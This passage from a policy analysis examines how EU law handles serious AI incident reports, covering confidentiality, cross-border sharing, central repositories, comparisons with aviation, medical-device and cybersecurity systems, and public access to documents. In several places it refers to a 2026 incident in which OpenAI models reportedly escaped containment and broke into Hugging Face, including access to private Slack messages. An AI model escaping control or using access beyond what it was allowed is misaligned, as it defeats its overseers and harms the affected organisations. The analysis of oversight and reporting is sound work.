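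These exchanges must not include "sensitive operational data", which covers data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, such as the name of a suspect under surveillance. If the police force developed the system itself, the technical documentation must remain on police premises, where only staff of the supervising authority with the right security clearance may see it. Other countries may therefore learn that a police system failed but not get enough detail to check their own systems.

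The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under a confidentiality agreement that guarantees adequate protection. This matters for AI models because most of the leading developers are American and a single incident can affect several continents. Without such an agreement, the AI Office couldn't give a regulator in California the confidential parts of a report from a Californian company. The AI Office could still discuss public information with the regulator, or the company could send the report to both of them.

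Article 78(2) complicates keeping a lasting record of incidents more than any other rule, because it requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If that purpose is a single investigation, the authority should delete the report when the case closes, subject to other laws on keeping records, but it can keep the report for longer if the purpose includes finding patterns over several years. The European Commission's draft guidance supports the longer period, because it describes incident reporting as an early warning system for spotting "potentially harmful patterns". The final guidance could make the longer period explicit.

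### The hiring tool after a month

The invented case of the Munich company's hiring tool shows the combined effect of these rules. A faulty update made the tool reject applicants with North African names in France, Belgium and Spain, and the company reported to all three countries by 14 September 2028. Suppose the company then withdrew the update, and that an Italian employer had recently started using the tool but had received too few applications for anyone to notice a pattern.

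On 4 October, a month after the French retailer noticed the problem, the French authority is still evaluating the tool and hasn't decided whether it presents a serious risk.

| | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| France | The company's report and the retailer's own account; probably also that Belgium and Spain are affected | What the Belgian and Spanish reports contain |
| Germany | Possibly nothing, unless France has asked for help in obtaining documents from Munich | That a German company's tool caused a serious incident |
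| Italy | Possibly nothing | That an employer in Italy uses the same tool |
| Commission | That incidents occurred in France, Belgium and Spain, and which tool was involved | The details in the three reports, if the authorities sent only summaries |

A warning would help Italy most, because applicants there may have missed out on jobs without knowing why. Withdrawing the update protects future applicants, but nobody is looking for the people it has already harmed. The Italian authority could find the case in ICSMS if the French authority has already created an entry, but it has no particular reason to search.

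The Commission is the only one of the four certain to hear from every affected country. It has to recognise that the three notices concern one event, which should be easy if each contains the tool's registration number. It could then warn Italy and Germany the same day, but Article 73(11) does not clearly require it to.

The result depends heavily on the French authority's decisions. If it had concluded in September that the tool presented a serious risk, it would have had to send an ordinary Safety Gate notice about the withdrawal of the update, and Germany and Italy would have received the notice. If it completes its evaluation in November and finds a breach of the Act, every member state will receive an Article 79 notice then.

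If the Munich company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would have reported to the AI Office, which would have informed Germany. The French authority would have known about the incident only because the retailer had told it, and Italy would have been no better informed.

### Testing the system against a central repository

A central repository would need to meet five conditions. The first four follow from the ordinary meaning of the term, and the fifth determines whether the repository would work as an early warning system:

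- **Complete intake:** one EU body receives every report of a given kind.
- **Common format:** reports record the same facts in the same way.
- **One store:** the reports are in one place.
- **Search:** other authorities can look through them.
- **Analysis:** someone studies the reports and sends the findings back to the authorities.

| Condition | High-risk systems reported to national authorities | Systemic-risk models |
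|---|---|---|
| Complete intake | Partly: the Commission hears of every incident but may not get the report | Yes, for the reports that companies submit |
| Common format | Partly: a draft form that countries need not adopt | Mostly: one template, based on a voluntary code |
| One store | No: national files, Safety Gate and ICSMS | Probably, at the AI Office |
| Search | Only for cases in ICSMS | No |
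| Analysis | Not required | Not required |

Reports on high-risk systems are too scattered to form a central repository. Reports on models are held in one place, but they don't serve as a central repository either, because the national authorities that might need them have no access. Reports on high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises are handled in much the same way as reports on models, except that the provider's country must receive the relevant information.

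The common format is the condition closest to being met. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft form for high-risk systems is meant to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data. But a common form is useful for this only if someone collects the completed copies.

The "Alert System" in the Commission's draft guidance would notify authorities of individual incidents at the time, but would not by itself be a repository of past ones. For example, an authority investigating a tool in 2030 could not use alerts alone to find out whether similar tools had failed in 2028.

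The Commission could probably build most of what is missing for high-risk systems without a new law. Article 34 of the market surveillance regulation describes ICSMS as a system for storing structured information on enforcement, which is broad enough to include incident reports. It also lets the Commission adopt detailed rules on how the system works. The Commission could add a section for AI incidents and ask authorities to upload each provider's completed form. Access would need limits, because customs officers and product inspectors who don't work on AI also use ICSMS. Reports on police systems would need separate treatment.

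Models would need a different solution, because the rules on ICSMS cover AI systems but not the models they are built on. The AI Office could start by giving national authorities a short summary of each model incident that might affect products in their countries. Article 78 allows this as long as the summary protects confidential information.

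## How other EU reporting systems store and share incidents

EU law already provides for central reporting systems in aviation, medical devices and cybersecurity. Only the aviation system has a long record. The cybersecurity platform is a few months old, and the medical device system has for years lacked the incident reports it is meant to hold.

| | Aviation | Medical devices | Digital products |
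|---|---|---|---|
| System | European Central Repository | Vigilance module of the EUDAMED database | Single reporting platform |
| Law | Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 | Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and 2017/746 | Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 |
| Who reports | Aviation staff and organisations | Manufacturers | Manufacturers and, later, some bodies that support open-source software |
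| Who runs it | European Commission | European Commission | ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency |
| Which authorities see the reports | Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU | National device authorities and the Commission | ENISA and the national cybersecurity teams of countries where the product is sold |
| What the public gets | Safety reviews and recommendations | Manufacturers' safety notices, once the module is in use | Details of known flaws, once a fix is available |

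### Aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and some other staff must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours. They usually tell their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The authority enters the report in a national database. According to *Regulation 376/2014*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, each member state then transfers the safety information in its database to the European Central Repository, which the Commission manages. The regulation allows 30 days to transfer a report.

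The duty covers near misses. If two aircraft come dangerously close but land safely, the crews still have to report it. Under the AI Act, a provider doesn't have to report an AI system's mistake if a dispatcher catches it in time.

Any aviation safety regulator or accident investigator in the EU can search the whole repository online. For example, an Italian official who suspects a faulty engine part can look up earlier failures in France without knowing whom to ask. Airlines and manufacturers can request extracts about their own work. The public doesn't get the reports, but member states publish yearly safety reviews, and published safety recommendations are available through ECCAIRS, the EU's aviation reporting portal.

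The repository held 953,633 reports at the end of 2014, according to the EU Aviation Safety Agency's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. That was before the current regulation started to apply, so the total must have passed a million long ago. There are too many reports to read individually, so analysts depend on the fields that the regulation makes compulsory and on a standard data format. The agency and national experts study the data together, and their findings contribute to the European Plan for Aviation Safety.

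Aviation law also protects people who report safety problems. Under a principle called "just culture", staff can report without fear of punishment unless they acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the guide to the reporting system from EASA, the EU aviation agency. For example, a mechanic can report that he fitted the wrong bolt by mistake without losing his job. National databases leave out the names of the people involved.

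The AI Act has no close equivalent. It places the reporting duty on companies, and the whistleblower protection in Article 87 covers people who report infringements. A doctor who admits trusting a wrong AI recommendation may not be reporting an infringement. Protection matters most for near misses, because often only the person who made or caught the mistake knows about it.

The repository took years to work well. It predates the 2014 regulation, which replaced a 2003 directive partly to make the stored reports more complete. Five years after the regulation entered into force, a European Commission review (2020) found that the reports had become more numerous, more complete and of better quality, but also described difficulties in applying the rules. The EU also had to rebuild the software, and released the first version of a centralised web platform only in 2020.

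### Medical devices

EUDAMED is the EU's database of medical devices. Its vigilance module is meant to receive manufacturers' reports of serious incidents and automatically forward each one to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Authorities in the other member states will also have access to the reports. Manufacturers' safety notices, which warn hospitals and patients about a faulty device, will be public.

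Article 90 of the medical device regulation also requires the Commission and the member states to monitor the reports for trends that may reveal new risks, whereas the AI Act contains no duty to analyse reports.

EUDAMED's design is therefore a good model for AI incidents, but its vigilance module has been very late. Lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2017 and expected the database to be running in 2020. Under the original rules, the whole database had to work before companies had to use any of it. In 2024, lawmakers allowed the Commission to introduce the six modules one at a time.

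Four EUDAMED modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, but the vigilance module was not among them. The four cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, according to the Irish medicines regulator's *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*. In December 2025, the Commission was still correcting quite basic functions. BIVDA, a British trade association for diagnostics firms, told its members that a new release let users change the device named in a follow-up report.

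The certification company DNV, in *EUDAMED mandatory use*, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the vigilance module's functions, while Medical Device Network, in *Medtech manufacturers urged not to delay addressing EUDAMED mandates*, expected the module to be mandatory by 2027. The dates are compatible because companies get six months' notice once the Commission confirms that a module works. The module does not seem to have become mandatory by early December 2026, so it holds no compulsory reports yet.

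The delays did not stop incident reporting, because the relevant duties depend on the Commission confirming that the database works. Until then, manufacturers report through national systems, as Osborne Clarke notes. The firm adds that the vigilance module will have no period of voluntary use, so all companies will have to switch at once. Other parts of the law did have to wait, such as coordinated assessments of clinical studies in several countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Date set for mandatory application of European database on medical devices* (2025).

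EUDAMED will eventually contain reports of injuries caused by AI medical devices, while reports of fundamental rights infringements by the same devices will go to national authorities under the AI Act. If a biased diagnostic tool causes both an injury and a rights infringement, one report could be in EUDAMED and the other in a national file, with no reference number linking them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

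The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The Act's main security requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

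A manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the early warning only has to indicate that a reportable event has occurred and name the member states where the product is available.

That list of countries determines who else learns of the event. Suppose a company in Munich sells smart door locks in Germany and Italy, and burglars start using a flaw to open them. The company reports once, and the platform delivers the report to ENISA and the German cybersecurity team at the same time. The German team must then share it without delay with its Italian counterpart, according to the European Commission's *CRA reporting* page. This applies even if no one has broken into an Italian home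 yet. Italy might have heard nothing about the Munich hiring tool described earlier, because reports under the AI Act go only to countries where an incident has occurred.

The German team may delay sharing in exceptional cases, for justified cybersecurity reasons. Criminals can exploit an unfixed flaw, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The Commission adopted detailed rules on such delays on 11 December 2025. Reports on stolen AI models raise the same concern.

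Manufacturers must inform affected users according to the risk, but they don't have to tell the public. ENISA adds a reported flaw to a European vulnerability database once the flaw is publicly known and a fix is available. ENISA must report on trends every two years, starting by September 2028. ENISA does not seem to have published how many reports have been received so far.

ENISA's platform was still not live on 29 June, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on legal technology, reported that the launch was planned for the day the duty began. ENISA had not yet published the platform's address then, but said it would do so before the launch. By mid-October, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) covered registration and use. Fixing the date in law seems to have produced a platform much faster than EUDAMED's approach, but a week's delay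 would have left companies with a 24-hour deadline and nowhere to send their reports.

AI software can also be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If criminals exploit a flaw in an AI programming assistant installed on people's computers, its manufacturer may have to report this to ENISA. In 2026, the European Commission consulted on draft guidance that covered, among other topics, the Act's overlap with the AI Act.

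### The proposed single entry point

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would create a single entry point for incident reports, one website where a company could meet several reporting duties. It is still a proposal, unlike the narrower Digital Omnibus on AI, which was proposed the same day and is now law.

At present, if criminals shut down a hospital's computers and copy its patient records, the hospital has to notify one authority about the attack and another about the data breach. It has to give similar but not identical information on each form. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the Commission wanted ENISA to run a single EU-wide entry point on the principle "report once, share many".

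EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion page by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, lists reports under five laws:

- the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity
- the GDPR, for personal data breaches
- DORA, for IT incidents in finance
- the eIDAS Regulation, on electronic identification and services such as digital signatures
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, on essential services

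Taylor Wessing also counts the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws affected. AI Act reports are not included. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add them.

Adding AI Act reports to the entry point would help most when an AI incident is also a cyberattack. If an AI agent broke into a Spanish hospital, the hospital could use the entry point to report the attack and the loss of patient data. Without this change, the agent's provider would report separately to the AI Office, and someone would have to notice that the reports described the same event. The change would help less with a biased hiring tool, which usually causes no incident under any of the five laws.

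The entry point would also receive some AI incidents that are not labelled as such. The AI Act requires companies with equivalent reporting duties under other laws, such as DORA, to report only infringements of fundamental rights, so they may report their other AI failures as ordinary IT incidents. Authorities will struggle to find these cases later unless the forms ask whether an AI system was involved.

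### Where the proposal stands

Many governments opposed a single EU entry point. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued against it in a joint paper in March 2026, the *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that critics thought the system would be complex and could endanger national security and the security of information systems. The security concern is reasonable, because a hacker who got into the entry point could read about weaknesses at banks, hospitals and power companies in every member state.

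The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, therefore replaced the EU entry point with one in each country. ENISA would only run an information point explaining which duties apply. The draft also gave countries 30 months to start using their entry points. The Commission had proposed 18 months for the EU entry point and could have extended this to 24.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to governments in June, made the plan still more flexible. Countries would "endeavour" to make their entry points work together, and ENISA would develop optional open-source software for them. Each country would keep control over what information it shared about cross-border incidents and who could see it.

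The Council planned to agree on its position in June but removed the item from the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. It reached agreement on 21 October and kept the national entry points, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

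The title of a draft mandate from June adds the AI Act to the laws the proposal would amend. This doesn't show that AI incident reports will go through the entry points, and The Brussels Times describes the agreed plan as covering cyber and data incidents.

Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but Parliament does not seem to have voted by early December. Even if the law entered into force in mid-2027, a 30-month period would run until the end of 2029.

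An entry point saves companies work by delivering one report to several authorities, but those authorities can search past reports only if someone also stores the reports together and grants access. Under the Council's May draft, countries could choose whether to use their entry points for exchanges between authorities.

### What the AI Act could adopt without a new law

The Commission can issue guidance at any time, but guidance isn't binding. It can adopt implementing acts, which set binding detailed rules, only where a law gives it the power. Anything that creates a new duty for companies or authorities needs legislation.

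| Feature | Possible under current law | Needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting form | Recommend one in guidance | Make companies in every country use it |
| Warnings to countries where a product is on sale | Add a field for those countries to the form, and warn them voluntarily | Require authorities to warn them |
| Shared store for high-risk systems | Add a section for AI incidents to ICSMS by implementing act | Require authorities to upload every report |
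| Shared information on models | Send national authorities summaries from the AI Office | Give them a right to search the reports |
| Near misses | Invite voluntary reports | Make reports compulsory |
| Analysis of trends | Study the reports and circulate the findings | Require regular analysis |
| Protection for staff who report mistakes | Encourage companies not to punish them | Give them a legal right to protection |
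| Use of the proposed entry points | Nothing | Include the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus or amend it separately |

The easiest improvement is to add a field for the countries where a product has been sold. Providers usually know this, and with that list the French authority could have warned Italy about the hiring tool on the first day. The Commission could add the field before it publishes the final guidance on Article 73.

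On 26 May 2026, a group of member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on shared templates for reporting cybersecurity incidents under NIS2, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* reports that the Commission now plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act. The AI Board's market surveillance group could agree on shared templates for AI incidents in the same way. Making them mandatory would be harder, because NIS2 gives the Commission the power to prescribe the format of reports and Article 73 of the AI Act does not. Rules on ICSMS could standardise what authorities enter in the database, but probably not the form that companies fill in.

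A requirement to report near misses would need the most careful drafting. Aviation has settled categories of dangerous event, such as two aircraft flying too close together, whereas AI systems constantly make harmless errors. Lawmakers could start with a short list of reportable events, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and extend it as authorities learn which reports are useful.

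If lawmakers create a central database, they will also have to decide what happens if it is late. The first high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and a database that still needs a legal basis is unlikely to be ready by then. The safest arrangement would be to keep national reporting until the database works, as the medical device rules do, and then require authorities to transfer the earlier reports. Without that transfer, the database would start empty, and authorities couldn't compare new failures with those from the first years of reporting.

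## What the public will see

The AI Act does not require anyone to publish a serious incident report, or even the number of reports authorities receive. The procedure in Article 73 ends when a national authority notifies the Commission, and the one in Article 55 ends when the provider reports to the AI Office. Neither article requires anyone to tell the people harmed. If the Munich company's hiring tool rejects applicants because of their names, three national authorities and the Commission will hear about it, but an applicant in Brussels may never find out why she didn't get an interview.

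In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) writes that reporting fosters transparency about how high-risk systems operate and so builds public trust. Reports that only officials read fit poorly with this justification for the duty. They may make AI safer, but they give the public little reason to trust it more.

### Confidentiality towards the public

The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 also limits what authorities can tell the public. It protects interests such as trade secrets, investigations and security, but it is narrower than a ban on publication, because Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text requires confidentiality "in such a manner as to protect" these interests. An authority can publish how many reports it received last year without revealing a trade secret or harming an investigation. The same is usually true of a short description without the company's name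 or technical details. The Commission seems to share this view to some extent, since its spokesman confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report.

Article 78(4) also preserves the authorities' right to issue warnings. If a system for ranking emergency calls kept putting heart attacks at the bottom of the list, an authority could name the product and tell dispatch centres to stop using it, even if the provider considered the fault a business secret. The EU's market surveillance regulation goes a little further: it requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users, and allows them to order a company to publish a warning. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the same tasks and powers for the AI systems it supervises.

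These rules leave a lot to the authority's judgement, and they were written with buyers of products in mind. The end users of a hiring tool are employers, so a warning could reach all of them without reaching the applicants who were wrongly rejected. The regulation also doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the AI Office has no equivalent instruction to inform the public about a model.

### Safety Gate and the database of high-risk systems

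National authorities must notify the Commission of incidents through the Safety Gate procedure. Safety Gate has a public website as well as a closed network for officials. The website shows selected information about dangerous products, usually a picture, the danger and the measure taken. A talking toy that an authority has recalled because its AI gave children dangerous advice could well appear there.

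A hiring tool is less likely to appear on the website, because the site is meant to help people recognise a product and stop using it, but nothing clearly rules it out. If an authority has only passed on an incident report and taken no action, there is no measure to publish. The public will probably see a few AI entries there, mostly about physical products. ICSMS, the database of market surveillance cases, must also have a public page with key information for end users, but the law does not specify that the page should include incidents.

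The EU database under Article 71 registers AI systems, not incidents. It covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. In practice, registration will become compulsory when the rules for those uses start to apply in December 2027.

| Type of entry | What might hint at an incident | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems in Annex III | Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which countries the provider has sold it | Yes |
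| Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | The same | Yes |
| Police, migration and border systems | Depends on the entry | No |
| Trials in real-world conditions | Whether the trial has been suspended or ended | Only if the provider agrees |

A journalist who saw the status "recalled" would know that something had happened, but not what. A provider may also withdraw a system because nobody was buying it. If the Munich company fixes its tool with an update and keeps selling it, the status does not change. The status is the only field that could attract attention, and the provider, which may want to avoid that attention, is responsible for entering it and keeping it up to date.

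Entries for trials are closed to the public by default, so a newspaper couldn't learn from the database that an authority had stopped a trial after someone was hurt.

### Decisions, annual reports and summaries

An incident is more likely to become public if it leads to a formal case, because the new Article 75d(4) requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises. It must give the parties' names, the main content of the decision and any penalties. The duty covers findings of a breach and binding commitments. It also seems to cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach, because Article 75c provides for those.

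A separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the procedure for model providers such as OpenAI. It does not require the European Commission to publish its decisions. It does let the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in a decision, which suggests that the Commission intends to show at least some decisions to others. A decision to fine OpenAI would almost certainly become public, but perhaps years after the incident.

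National authorities report to the Commission every year under Article 74(2), but these reports do not have to cover serious incidents or be published. The Commission could choose to include incident figures in its periodic evaluations of the AI Act, which are public.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2). The summaries describe risk assessment results and safeguards in general terms, and companies may remove anything commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker. The Code does not require companies to publish a summary of a serious incident report, but an incident might lead a company to rewrite its Model Report, and a careful reader might notice the change in that report's summary.

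### Asking the Commission for a report

Any EU citizen or resident can request documents from the Commission under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001. The regulation covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written. The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so an incident report it receives from a company is a Commission document.

The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and can extend this by another 15. It can refuse if disclosure would undermine one of several interests:

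- **Commercial interests**, such as the details of how a company trains its models.
- **The purpose of inspections, investigations and audits.**
- **Public security**, for example if the report describes a hole that attackers could still use.

The Commission must disclose a document covered by the exceptions for commercial interests or investigations if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This override does not apply to the public security exception. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission should release the rest.

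To refuse access to a document, the Commission normally has to read it and explain why disclosing a particular passage would cause harm. The EU courts have made an exception for certain investigation files, where the Commission may presume that any disclosure would cause harm and refuse without examining the document. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the exception covers files on state aid and mergers, infringement cases against member states that have not yet reached court, and ongoing inquiries by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

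The courts reason that the laws on these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and bind the Commission to secrecy. Otherwise, a company without access to a rival's merger file could get it by filing an ordinary access request.

### The dispute over X's risk report

No access request or Ombudsman case about an AI Office incident report seems to be public so far. The closest precedent concerns X, formerly Twitter, which must assess the risks of its platform every year under the Digital Services Act and send the Commission a report.

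A journalist asked for X's first report on 26 September 2023, less than two weeks after the Commission received it. The Commission refused, and after opening a formal investigation into X that December, it added the need to protect that investigation to its reasons. It argued that its files under the Digital Services Act deserved the same presumption against disclosure as merger files, and that platforms would become reluctant to cooperate if their reports could be made public.

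The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, disagreed. In her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), dated 7 May, she found maladministration. She argued mainly that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, with confidential passages removed, whether or not an investigation is under way, so X could not have expected the whole document to stay secret. She said the Commission should have read the report, consulted X where necessary, and decided passage by passage what to release.

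The Commission had also argued that wanting to check whether a platform complies with the law is a private interest. The Ombudsman rejected this argument and said the public needs timely information about risks, partly because new AI tools are appearing quickly.

The journalist gained little from winning. X had published a redacted version in November 2024, when the law required it to, but the Commission never agreed to assess the redacted parts. The Ombudsman can criticise a refusal, but only the EU courts can overturn it.

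The Ombudsman's work on AI has so far concerned subjects other than serious incident reports. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three open inquiries, into the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that the inquiry into the Code began in February 2026, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, and is about data on energy consumption. The standards inquiry comes closest to the issue of access to documents. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), raised the question of how it would handle public requests for documents about standard-setting.

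### What a request for the Hugging Face report would face

If a journalist asked for the report OpenAI filed about the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission would probably refuse and again invoke a general presumption against disclosure. Its case would be stronger than it was with X. The AI Act doesn't require OpenAI or the Commission to publish the report at any stage, so the Ombudsman's main argument would not apply. The Commission's procedural regulation also resembles the merger rules in restricting access to the file. Only the company facing a fine can see it, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings.

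The journalist would still have good counterarguments. The regulation's confidentiality rules protect documents obtained for formal proceedings, and the Commission had not opened any against OpenAI by early December 2026. Even in formal proceedings, the rules protect documents only "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information". The Commission may also disclose material that a company claims is confidential if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a chance to object.

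Without formal proceedings, the Commission would have to rely on its information requests to OpenAI or argue, as it did in the dispute over X, that it needs confidentiality while it decides whether to open a case. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI in the coming weeks, as Bloomberg's sources expect, the journalist's chances will fall.

Commercial interests are a weaker ground than usual for withholding the basic facts, because OpenAI has already published a technical report on the incident and let outsiders investigate it, as Fischer and Presta note. It could hardly object to the release of information that is already on its website. Parts of the serious incident report about its security or unreleased models could still stay secret.

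The most valuable parts of the report may be the date on its first page and the list of promised repairs. The date would show whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline, and the list would let outsiders check whether the company made the repairs. A request for only these parts would have a better chance than a request for the whole report, because the Commission would find it harder to explain how releasing a date could cause harm. The Commission did refuse to tell a reporter the date of OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but that refusal was not a formal decision that anyone can challenge.

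The process could easily outlast public interest in the incident. In the case of X, the Ombudsman's final decision came more than two and a half years after the journalist's request.

### Requests to national authorities

National authorities will hold most of the full reports on high-risk systems, and national freedom-of-information laws will apply to them. In Sweden, official documents are public unless a secrecy law protects them, while other countries give regulators wider exemptions. A journalist who asked the French, Belgian and Spanish authorities for their reports on the Munich hiring tool might get three different answers. But Article 78 applies in all three countries, so none of the authorities could simply release the company's source code or trade secrets.

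The Commission will also hold the national authorities' notices about these incidents. A member state can ask the Commission not to disclose a document that came from that state, but must base its objection on the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001.

### What the public had in 2026

In practice, the public learned about the incidents of 2026 from companies, researchers and journalists. Officials released information piecemeal. Commission spokespeople confirmed some reports when journalists asked, but Euractiv and The Next Web gave opposite accounts of whether one of those reports concerned the German wiki. According to Bot Mutiny, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin.

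Company posts contained far more detail, but each company chose what to include. Shortly after OpenAI's first announcement, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know: how hard it had been for the models to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. A root cause analysis under the Code of Practice should answer some of these questions, but it goes to the AI Office.

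Two public databases try to collect such incidents. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project whose editors gather published material on each event. By autumn, its entry about the Hugging Face incident, *Incident 1604*, linked to 12 "reports", meaning published accounts rather than filings with a regulator. Eight were news articles, three were posts by the companies, and one was a reconstruction by outside researchers. The editors' notes give a dated sequence of events and list techniques that the agents attempted, including getting into private Slack messages. They add that some of the attempts may not have succeeded.

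The other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It finds and classifies incidents automatically from news stories. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, has a summary and an explanation, both marked as AI-generated, and a warning not to present them as the OECD's official view.

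The warning is needed because the entry classifies the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, although the harms it lists are economic and reputational. Under the AI Act, that classification requires a serious and irreversible disruption, and it would shorten OpenAI's reporting deadline under the Code from five days to two. The monitor is useful for finding news about an incident, but not for deciding whether a company had to report it.

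A larger weakness of both databases is that they can include only what someone has made public. When agents break into a well-known company, reporters from several countries cover it, but they may not cover a tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants at a few medium-sized employers. Official reports would therefore add the most to public knowledge when an incident doesn't look dramatic.

### What alignment with the OECD means

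The Commission wants incident reporting under Article 73 to follow the OECD's work where possible. Its announcement of the draft guidance mentions the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and its Common Reporting Framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as what harm occurred, who suffered it and what kind of system was involved.

Alignment would mean using similar definitions and asking similar questions, so that a researcher could compare incidents in France and Japan. It wouldn't oblige the Commission to send reports to the OECD or to publish them. Confidential reports to EU authorities will not appear in the monitor, because it relies on news stories.

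Incident reports under the Act also can't completely match the OECD's monitor, because the monitor includes hazards, which companies don't have to report under the Act. Anyone comparing the two would first have to remove the hazards from the OECD's figures.

### The arguments for and against publication

Few people in the EU have argued specifically about whether to publish AI incident reports. The dispute over X's risk report is the best guide to the positions. There, the Commission argued for confidentiality, while a journalist and the Ombudsman argued for disclosure.

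One reason to publish is that other companies can learn from a failure before they repeat it. Arnold and Llerena, who write mainly about American law, observe that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face incident came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI's competitors. A regulator with a few dozen specialists can't match that range of expertise. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to pass information to companies that may have the same weakness.

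Publication also lets people check the regulator. If the AI Office received ten reports and acted on none, it might have good reasons, but at present nobody outside could ask about them. The journalist in the X case made a similar argument, adding that public bodies needed the information to decide whether to keep using the platform. The same applies to a city council buying a hiring tool.

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will write less if they expect their reports to be made public. This did not persuade the Ombudsman in the case of X, because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't. The argument is stronger for incident reports. X knew that it owed a report every year, but the provider of a model has to decide for itself whether a doubtful event counts as serious, and in its first report it may have to speculate about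 its own mistakes. If that speculation could be in the newspapers within a week, the company's lawyers would advise it to speculate less, or to conclude that the event was not reportable.

Security is a good reason to delay publishing a report, but rarely a reason to withhold it permanently. A description of how agents escaped from a test is dangerous while other companies use the same faulty software, but much less dangerous once they have fixed it. Trade secrets usually concern particular passages, which an authority can remove. Publication can also be unfair to the company, because an early report may blame a system that later turns out to have worked properly.

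These objections apply mainly to full, early reports with names. The authorities could publish less than that:

| What they could publish | What the public would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly numbers, by type of harm and sector | A sense of whether companies report and authorities act | Very low numbers can point to a single company |
| Anonymous summaries | Lessons for other companies | Few companies make systemic-risk models, so readers may guess the name |
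| A named summary after the investigation | An account that someone has checked | It may appear years later |
| The date of a report on an incident that is already public | A way to check deadlines | Hardly any |

Arnold and Llerena support letting companies submit anonymous and combined reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem early. That would encourage companies to report openly, but it would suit near misses better than serious incidents. An authority that has to order a recall within days needs to know whose product it is. It can receive the full report and remove the company's name before publishing a summary, as aviation regulators do in their safety reviews.

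Article 78 does not prevent the Commission or national authorities from publishing any of this now, as long as they protect the information it covers. For high-risk systems, the first yearly count would probably be close to zero, since hardly any reports are due yet. Publishing a count for 2026 would still be useful as a baseline for measuring how quickly reporting grows after December 2027. For models, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and how many of them the companies had reported. A published count would have answered at least part of that question.
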